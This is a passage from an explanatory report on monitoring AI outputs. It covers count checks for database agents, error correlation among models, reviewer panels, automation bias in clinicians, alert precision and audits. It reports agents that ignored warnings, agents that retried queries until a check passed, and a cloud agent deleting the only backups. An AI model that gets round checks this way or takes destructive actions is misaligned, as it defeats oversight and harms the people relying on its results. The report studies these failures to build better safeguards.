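| Warning plus permission to abstain | 18.2% |
| Withholding the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% |

Without the extra queries, the judge had almost no evidence to use, because a wrong count looks like a right one, so letting it block answers made little difference. With the queries, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones.

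The agents mostly ignored this evidence when it came as advice. They still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs where the judge had flagged it. In tests with an earlier version of the warning, the agents' average stated confidence was 0.43 after a warning and 1.00 on clean runs, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

When a short instruction allowed agents to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. With the same instruction but no warning, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so the agents needed both the warning and permission to abstain. Even with both, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When SilentGuard withheld the count, no open model answered wrongly more than 4% of the time.

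Among the frontier models, Sol gave wrong answers in 2.3% of faulty runs when warned and allowed to abstain, compared with 35.9% for Terra and 45.1% for Luna. When the researchers told all three to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on questions without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models had probably become too reluctant to answer.

Hiding the suspicious count also mattered. In another version, the software accepted only checked counts but left the failed one visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong with the open models and 33.9% with the frontier models. About half of the open models' wrong answers in this version came from agents that tried other queries until one passed, then reported its count. As with other retries, each new query gave an error another chance to get through.

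### Rules learned from clean runs

The count identity doesn't help with a tool that books flights or reports the weather. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) use software that learns relations from fault-free runs. For example, it may find that a price was always positive, that the flight number in a reply always matched the one in the request, or that one value was always the same linear function of another. The software learned about 15,000 such rules, which the researchers call contracts, from 400 fault-free runs in under two seconds.

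The rules flagged 79.6% of planted silent faults and 1.39% of clean results. They caught only about 46% of the faults modeled on incidents in Wu's personal assistant, which were written by someone who had not seen the rule types. The lower rate reflects errors inside plausible text, of which the rules caught only 22%, compared with 83% of errors in structured values.

When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result visible, adds a warning and lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. The list of tools seems to have been the useful part. In a separate experiment, a warning without the list did about as well as no warning, and adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

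Warnings also help only if the error matters to the task. One rule for a simulated shop required the net payment on an order to equal the total price of its items, unless the customer had cancelled. When the researchers made these amounts differ, one model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the warning. When they instead gave orders an impossible status, the warning raised the number of completed tasks from 6 to 20.

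A learned rule may be a coincidence, so it can wrongly reject a good result. SilentGuard, which can also use such rules, estimates each rule's false alarm rate as

1/(n + 2)

where n is the number of clean examples in which the rule held. The estimate is 10% after 8 examples and 1% after 98. SilentGuard withholds a result if the estimate for a broken rule is at most 1%, and otherwise only warns. In the tests, no learned rule had more than 52 examples, which gives 1.85%, so SilentGuard never withheld a result because of one.

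SilentGuard treats the count identity as exact, with a false alarm rate of zero. The identity follows from the logic of counting, but missing values and changing totals make the zero rate slightly optimistic in practice. The identity held in all 25 live queries the researchers tried. If those queries were the only evidence for it, the formula would estimate a false alarm rate of 3.7%, and SilentGuard would only warn.

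Learned rules did not help with the catalog questions, probably because a wrong count usually fits the same patterns as a right one. They fired in 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the clean ones.

### Withheld answers and missed faults

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. In the faulty runs on open models, it reported 95.8% of the time that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault that ignores "not", because the original count can be right under that fault.

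Faults are less common in normal use. Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of runs had a fault, an agent with SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

They also tried having the software recover the right count by another route. On the faults this repair was designed for, it gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs and wrong ones in only 3.0%. They then tested it on six new types of fault, without a language model:

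| Safeguard | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Of the 102 wrong counts in the repair version, 49 were labeled as software-verified. These are worse than unlabeled wrong counts because the label gives users a reason to trust them. All 53 of SilentGuard's wrong answers came from faults that kept the counts consistent.

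Agents recovered the right answer much more often in a test on nine real services, where researchers gave them documentation that misspelled one filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The count identity contributed little to this improvement. A simple validator that compared filter names with the service's published list did just as well alone. It rejected the misspelled name before the query ran, so the agent could correct it. When the name was right but the documentation gave the wrong date format, that validator left every answer wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

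The extra queries take time. The count check needs two extra queries for each condition, or about five per question in the main test. The average faulty run took 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard and 9.2 without, though SilentGuard still took less than half as long as the model judge. Stopping at the first failed test would reduce the extra queries on faulty results to 2.3 on average and still catch as many faults.

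Testing each record in a list can't reveal one that the service left out, as with omissions in clinical advice. If a service's wrong answers are all consistent with one another, extra queries barely help to detect them. When the researchers built such a service, the full count check caught only 2.8% of its wrong counts.

Many tasks have no exact relation to test. Dip and colleagues examined 84 operations offered by 13 well-documented services and found an exact check for 61, including every search. But only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a record by its ID had one. Looking up a child's weight is this kind of operation. The weight is not part of a total that could be checked, and if the chart is wrong, a repeated query returns the same wrong weight.

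## Second opinions from repeated samples, other models and people

The hospital's database can't confirm a child's recorded weight, but the hospital can get a second opinion on the order by asking the model again, asking a different model, or having a nurse look at the child. If two opinions disagree, at least one is wrong, but two that agree may both contain the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

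Suppose the model and a second model each get 5% of doses wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If every error has a cause that affects both models, both are wrong in 5% of cases and the second model adds nothing. In general,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each model and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together.

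Suppose that the hospital holds every order on which the models disagree, and that the models always give the same wrong dose when both are wrong. This check has a coverage of (1 − p)(1 − ρ) and a false alarm rate of p(1 − ρ).

| Correlation (ρ) | Both wrong | Coverage | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

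With a correlation of 0.5, the models fail together about ten times as often as independent models would. If the two wrong doses differ, the disagreement still triggers the check, so it does better than the table suggests. It misses the error when both models give the same wrong dose.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which examines voting among models that read images and text, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes n correlated votes are worth:

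n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between votes, ten votes are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote. Each model's individual errors average out as more models vote, but the errors they share do not. A large family of similar models can also dominate a simple majority vote while contributing little more than one independent vote.

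### Programs written separately

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran every program on the same million test cases.

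Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. These comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson had already removed ambiguities from the specification, so they attributed the shared faults to the difficulty of the problem and common misconceptions.

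In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle.

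Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. About 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average, just below the maximum of 419, because voting left nearly all of a shared mistake in place.

A broader experiment found a similar partial benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

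### How often models give the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

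Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree on the same wrong answer more often than if they guessed at random. A second opinion fails when both models make the same mistake, whatever the cause. But the cause matters when choosing a model as a reviewer, because changing the model won't help if the question itself is the problem.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' wrong answers as a baseline to adjust for tempting wrong options. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected. Pairs whose ordinary answers differed most in meaning shared as many errors as the most similar pairs.

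Tieman and Markou had more success with a less obvious measure, which was how much a compression program could shorten two models' responses by storing them together. This reveals shared patterns in the text. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was fairly weak, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a better monitor. A team should be wary of choosing a reviewer because its answers sound different.

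More accurate models also tend to share more errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for company and model size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so they don't give a reliable figure for the best current models.

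A more recent test, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, suggests that models still share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group is wrong at once. That rate limits any method that selects one of the models' answers, because the method can't select a correct answer that no model gave. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so perfect selection could have been right on at most 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2%.

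Seventeen problems are not many, and a faulty answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. The limit also applies only to choosing an answer, not to detecting a possible error. If the 67 models give many different wrong answers to a problem, no vote can select the right one, but the disagreement is still a strong warning.

A vote can also go wrong when the models differ in quality. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, whose accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A simple majority of such a group could outvote the best model even when that model is right.

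### Asking the same model again

The cheapest second opinion is another answer from the same model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated answers can differ. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this variation into a measure of uncertainty:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten.
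2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "2 mg" and "two milligrams" count as one answer.
3. Estimate the probability of each group, for example from its share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of group i.

If five answers recommend 2 mg, three recommend 7 mg and two recommend 4 mg, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten recommend the same dose, it is 0. The hospital could hold any order whose entropy is above a chosen threshold.

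Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. In the study's main comparison, semantic entropy had an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without the grouping. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

Semantic entropy works best when the model lacks the answer and generates a different made-up one each time. Farquhar and colleagues say it isn't designed to detect errors that a model repeats consistently, such as a falsehood learned in training. The child's order could easily be a repeated error. If the software gave the model another patient's chart, all ten answers would be 7 mg and the entropy would be zero.

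A model can make a similar error each time it answers the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities. Across four sets of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. By the formula for correlated votes, averaging any number of answers from one model is worth at most 1.1 to 1.4 independent estimates, and averaging across many models is worth at most 1.7 to 2.7.

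These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently. But the evidence on semantic entropy isn't encouraging, since Chakrabarti found lower scores on false claims from larger Qwen3 models than on those from smaller ones.

### What reviewing models see

A second model can review the first model's output instead of just answering the question again. It receives the output, usually with the original request and sometimes with records the first model didn't use. It returns a verdict, often with a reason and a level of confidence. Researchers score the reviewer on outputs already known to be right or wrong, measuring its coverage and false alarm rate.

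A reviewer that knows no more than the first model is likely to approve errors it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models judging without an answer key overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues found that judges favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate.

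Giving a judge more evidence can help more than using a better judge. In SilentGuard's tests, for instance, the model judge caught few wrong counts until it received the results of extra queries.

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested a verifier inside software that detects and repairs an agent's failures. In one experiment, simulated tools returned plausible wrong results without raising an error. Systems without the verifier passed on silent failures in 13.2% to 17.6% of their outputs, while none got through with the verifier.

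That result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed both the verifier and the templates that generated the faults. When a live language model used the tools, the verifier raised the detection rate only from 20.0% to 46.7%, so it helped but didn't eliminate silent failures outside the first experiment. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and the agent completed 29 tasks without the verifier and 30 with it.

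### A panel of reviewers for infrastructure changes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel of reviewing models for AI agents that manage cloud computing systems. In the paper's example, an agent needs to free disk space. It finds a folder called "active", takes the name to mean that backups are in progress, and deletes the contents. The folder held the only copies from which the company could restore its database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it.

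In He and Yu's system, software sends each proposed change to two, four or seven reviewers, depending on the risk. Each reviewer receives:

- the proposed change and the conditions that must still hold afterward
- a record of what the agent observed and why it wants the change
- a read-only copy of the parts of the system that the reviewer is allowed to see

The reviewers come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Each votes to approve or reject the change and gives a reason. The system weights the votes by the reviewers' past reliability, and certain roles can veto a change. A separate program carries out the change only after checking that the right reviewers approved it.

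He and Yu tested this on invented scenarios, running each one five times. The results below are for 250 safe changes and 120 unsafe ones:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The fixed rules covered obvious dangers, such as deleting a database table without naming a backup. They checked only the structured request, not the agent's evidence, so they couldn't detect changes that were dangerous only in context.

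The single-model panel did no better than an agent reviewing its own work. Variety may not explain the whole difference between 21.0% and 0.3%, because the single-model panel used only a compact, fast model, while the mixed panel also included larger ones. He and Yu's stress test suggests that reviewer quality mattered too. When they resampled the votes as if the reviewers' errors were independent, the single-model panel still approved 4.9% of unsafe changes, compared with 0.1% for the mixed panel.

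Shared errors would also hurt the mixed panel. When the reviewers' errors were fully correlated in the stress test, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. The reviewers' roles also mattered. With generic instructions instead of specialist ones, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones.

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and labeled them themselves, so real changes could easily produce a higher rate. Still, this is one of the more promising designs for catching plausible but wrong actions, because the reviewers see the state of the system as well as the command. The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds with two reviewers to 4.12 seconds with seven, which is negligible before deleting a backup.

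### Monitors for unusual inputs and scenes

Some monitors look for signs that a model is in an unfamiliar situation, without judging its output directly. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them on a small network that classified traffic signs and everyday objects. One monitor examined the input image, another the network's internal activity, and the third the network's confidence. The tests used 79 sets of images with problems such as new kinds of object, fog, snow and camera faults.

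Overall, the monitors were no more accurate than random alarms, but their scores varied widely. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the input monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. The monitors also rejected many correct answers. On familiar traffic signs, the network scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor that could cancel its answers.

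The network and monitors are old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The underlying difficulty remains, because a model can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. A painkiller order for a 20 kg child is also an ordinary input.

More recent monitors for robots and cars check the meaning of a scene. In *Semantic anomaly detection with large language models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) used an object detector to list what was visible to a car's camera, then asked a language model whether anything in the list might cause the car to make a mistake. One test scene was a truck carrying traffic lights. A detector would be correct to report traffic lights there, and each light looks normal. But a car that treats them as signals for its own lane will behave wrongly, and a collision envelope cannot represent that mistake.

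Such a monitor could also have helped in the invented example of the closed road, where cones across an empty lane mean that the car should not enter. But if the detector misses the cones, they won't be in the list the language model receives, and it will treat the road as open. Giving the camera image to a model that can interpret pictures removes the detection step, though both the monitor and the driving software still depend on what the camera captures.

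Delay is a bigger problem for a car than for a cloud system. At 15 m/s, our car travels 22 m in 1.45 seconds and 62 m in 4.12 seconds, but it needs less than 19 m to stop. A monitor as slow as He and Yu's panel could return its result after the car had entered the closure.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage check for robots. A fast monitor converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with those from normal operation. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model decides whether the robot needs a fallback. Meanwhile, the planner chooses only movements that keep the fallback available until the slower model has finished.

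The fast monitor detected anomalies better than the GPT models in the comparison, even when it used a fairly small language model. The design works well with a Simplex controller because the slow model determines whether something is wrong, while the planner makes sure there is still time to act on the result. But a mistake in a scene that resembles normal driving may never reach the slow model.

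### People and models checking each other

Most of the checks so far apply to a model's output, but a model can also review a person's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. A language model read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious any problem it found was. The clinician made the final decision.

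The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research and had an interest in the result.

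This is good evidence that a second opinion can reduce errors in real clinics. Clinicians and language models learn in different ways, so they may share fewer mistakes than two models do, which probably helped. However, the tool relied on the clinician's notes. If the notes didn't mention that a child was drowsy, the tool could prompt the clinician to check for drowsiness but couldn't detect it.

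A model's advice can influence the person reviewing it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed breast X-rays alongside a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every wrong suggestion was a valid category, so a format check would have passed it.

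People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave advice from a language model to physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using such models. Those who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received deliberately wrong advice in half of the cases scored 73.3%.

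These experiments included more errors than a good system would make, and participants may have been less careful than they would be with real patients. But people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so reviewers of a very accurate model could be even less alert.

The order of the opinions may also matter. At Penda, clinicians wrote down their own judgment before the model commented on it. The radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image, which made it easier to adopt. A hospital could therefore ask a nurse to calculate the dose before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but it gives the hospital a second, independent calculation.

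A person giving a second opinion also needs to see the relevant facts and judge them correctly. A remote worker failed to do this when they cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus.

### The new information in each opinion

Because of the detection bound, the value of a second opinion depends on the information it adds. The methods add very different things:

| Second opinion | New information | Could catch | Would probably miss |
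|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | How much its answers vary | A dose it guessed because the weight was missing | A dose based on the wrong chart every time |
| Different model, same record | The effects of different training | A slip in the calculation | A wrong weight in the record |
| Reviewer with more records | Facts the first model did not use | A dose based on another patient's weight | A fact nobody recorded |
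| Scene monitor | General knowledge of what a scene means | Cones across an empty lane | A closure the camera cannot see |
| Nurse at the bedside | Direct observation of the patient | A child who is too drowsy for another dose | A problem the nurse doesn't look for |

The case of the drowsy child shows why the number of opinions can be misleading. If nobody recorded the earlier dose, ten samples from the model will probably all recommend 2 mg, and seven different models reading the same chart will probably agree. One nurse who looks at the child could stop the order. If the earlier dose is in the medication record, a fairly weak model with access to that record could also stop the order, and could do the same check for every patient on the ward.

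A hospital may therefore gain more from buying access to another record than from buying another model. More capable reviewers are worth paying for when the evidence is already in the chart and the current reviewer fails to use it.

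## False alarms, fallbacks and audits

Suppose the hospital buys a reviewer that catches 80% of wrong orders and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 2% of 10,000 orders are wrong, the reviewer catches 160 of the 200 errors but also flags 980 of the 9,800 correct orders. A pharmacist who checks all 1,140 alerts will find a real error in only about one in seven.

### Precision when errors are rare

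The share of alerts that are real errors is called *precision*. If p is the share of orders that are wrong, c is the coverage and f is the false alarm rate, then

precision = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

The table shows what happens to this reviewer when the model improves, again for 10,000 orders.

| Orders that are wrong | False alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
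| 2% | 10% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 16 | 100 | 14% |

With the better model, only 4 wrong orders get past the reviewer instead of 40, so patients are safer. But the pharmacist has almost as many alerts to read and finds a tenth as many errors. If each alert takes two minutes, finding one error used to take about 14 minutes and now takes more than two hours. To restore the old precision, the false alarm rate has to fall by the same factor as the error rate did.

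The hospital could pass the alerts to a second reviewer with the same coverage and false alarm rate, and interrupt the pharmacist only when both flag an order. At an error rate of 2%, both would flag 128 wrong orders and 98 correct ones, which raises precision to 57% but lowers coverage to 64%. The improvement is smaller if the reviewers' mistakes are correlated.

### Alerts that doctors override

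Hospitals have a lot of experience with imprecise alerts. Physicians at one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, according to Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a median override rate of 87% for such alerts. It also describes a medical center whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant, giving a precision of about 8%. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

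An override doesn't prove that an alert was wrong. In Medina, the most common reasons for overriding were that the physician would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Many of these alerts may therefore have done some good.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and start to dismiss the ones that matter. If our pharmacist dismissed 92% of alerts without regard to their content, the hospital would correct only about 13 of the 160 errors the reviewer caught, and coverage would fall from 80% to about 6%. Real pharmacists surely choose better than that, but we can't tell how much better from override rates alone.

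High override rates are not inevitable. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, which examined 46,212 medication alerts, physicians accepted between 71% and 78%, depending on the type of visit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that doctors overrode only 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% for everyone else. The doctors may have reasoned that patients who had tolerated the drug once would do so again. That reasoning isn't always safe, but an alert that took the patient's history into account could probably interrupt doctors less often.

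Some false alarms come from bad timing. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a patient's home medications. It fired when physicians opened the form before the pharmacists had finished their part. Fixing this kind of timing fault removes false alarms without reducing coverage.

### Choosing a fallback

In control engineering, the fallback often does little harm. A car that brakes for a false alarm usually loses a few seconds, but it may be hit from behind, so Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, treats a false stop sign as a hazard. The example requires the detector to report no false sign in more than 99% of frames. At 30 frames per second, that still allows a false sign about every three seconds, so the car should brake only after detecting the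 sign in several frames.

Holding a drug order, an answer or a repair can do more harm than an unnecessary stop. Whether holding is worthwhile depends on precision as well as on the harm. With the original model, the reviewer holds about six correct orders for each wrong one. If holding a wrong order prevents all of its harm, the reviewer does more good than harm only when a wrong order would do more than six times as much harm as delaying a correct one. With the better model, it would have to do more than 62 times as much harm as the delay. A tenfold overdose of a strong painkiller may well be that harmful, but a slightly low dose isn't.

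There are several alternatives to simply letting the output through:

| Fallback | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The software withholds the painkiller order | The child stays in pain until someone else writes an order |
| Ask a person | A nurse weighs the child and decides | The nurse's time, a delay and the nurse's own mistakes |
| Act in reversible steps | An agent moves old backups to a holding folder and deletes them after 30 days | The disk space stays full for a month |
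| Limit what the model may do | The model may order only two common painkillers | Patients who need another drug wait, even when the model would have been right |

The usual fallback is to ask a person, but that person needs enough time and information to decide. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A pharmacist who must read 63 alerts to find one error probably doesn't have a realistic role.

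Reversible steps give people time to discover an error. If deleted backups are kept for a month, somebody has that month to notice that the "old" backups were the only copies. But some steps can't be reversed, such as giving an injection or sending an email that reveals a patient's diagnosis.

Limits on the model's authority work best when something else can make the decision. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering and space operations in which learned models only propose actions. A rules engine then checks each important action against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that foundation models help vehicles perceive and plan but never control them directly. Leaving the final decision to physics software is sensible for a satellite because engineers can calculate its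 orbit. There is no validated calculation of whether a drowsy child should get another dose, so a hospital using this design would still need a person to decide.

### Comparing abstention with chance

A monitor that withholds answers should do better than withholding them at random, and the agent monitor described earlier mostly did not. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the monitor withholds the most suspicious answers first.

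| Share answered | Wrong answers released, monitor | Error rate, monitor | Wrong answers released, random | Error rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 90% | 60 | 6.7% | 90 | 10% |
| 70% | 28 | 4% | 70 | 10% |
| 50% | 15 | 3% | 50 | 10% |

A graph can compare them, with the share answered on the horizontal axis and the error rate among released answers on the vertical axis. Random abstention gives a flat line at 10% on average. The further the monitor's curve lies below that line, the better it selects. A perfect monitor would withhold all 100 errors and nothing else, reaching a zero error rate at 90% answered.

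The check on database counts clearly beats random abstention because it greatly reduced the error rate among released answers. A smaller advantage may be luck. In the invented example, withholding 100 of the 1,000 answers at random catches 10 errors on average, and usually between 5 and 15. Catching 12 could therefore easily be chance, but a monitor that catches 40 is clearly better than random withholding.

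A single curve also doesn't show which patients' orders the monitor withholds. If infants' doses are the hardest to get right, a monitor can improve its curve by withholding every order for an infant. A hospital should therefore plot a separate curve for each important group of patients.

### Auditing released outputs

Following up the alerts gives the monitor's precision, but finding missed errors requires checking orders that it let through. If a share r of released orders is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen orders is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

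r ≈ 3/n

To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the hospital needs to check about 3,000 orders and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs to check about 4,700 in total. At one minute per order, checking 3,000 orders takes 50 hours, which is feasible for a hospital. The same method is unworkable for aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, because it would require three billion flight hours without a failure.

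An audit can also estimate coverage. In the original example, the reviewer let 8,860 orders through. Suppose pharmacists check 1,000 of them and find 5 errors. That suggests about 44 missed errors among all 8,860, so the reviewer caught about 160 of 204, or 78%. Because the audit found only 5 errors, the estimate is imprecise, and the true coverage could be from about 61% to 92%.

These calculations depend on two conditions that are easy to break. First, the auditors have to recognize errors. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if they read the same wrong chart as the model, they may notice none. Second, the sample must contain enough of the cases that matter. If 2% of orders are for infants, a random sample of 3,000 orders includes about 60 for infants. Even if all 60 are right, up to 5% of infants' orders could be wrong, so the hospital should sample those orders separately.

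An audit applies only to the model version that produced the outputs. In the driving study, coverage fell during training, which shows why an old figure can't be carried over to a new version. The hospital can save work by running the new version on the same 3,000 cases and checking only the orders that changed. If 5% changed, it would check 150. This works only if the old cases still resemble current ones and the developers haven't used them to tune the new version. Reusing old cases is also harder with agents, because their actions change what they see next.

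Sometimes a hospital can't tell right away whether a model's orders were right. If the model writes 200 orders a day and it takes 30 days to learn whether an order was right, the hospital will have released 6,000 orders before it gets the first results. At a 1% error rate, 60 of those would be wrong. Starting with a tenth of the orders would cut this to 6. The hospital also has to save the model's input for each order, since the chart may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

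If the hospital never learns the correct answers, it can plant known errors and count how many the monitor catches, though this tests only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. It can also have two pharmacists audit the same orders separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second pharmacist found half of the first one's errors, and so probably about half of all errors, which suggests a total of 30. Together they found 25, so both missed about 5. If they tend to overlook the same things, the number missed is higher. For a task where nobody could recognize a serious error even afterward, it is safer to limit what the model may do.

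### Standards for aircraft and road vehicles

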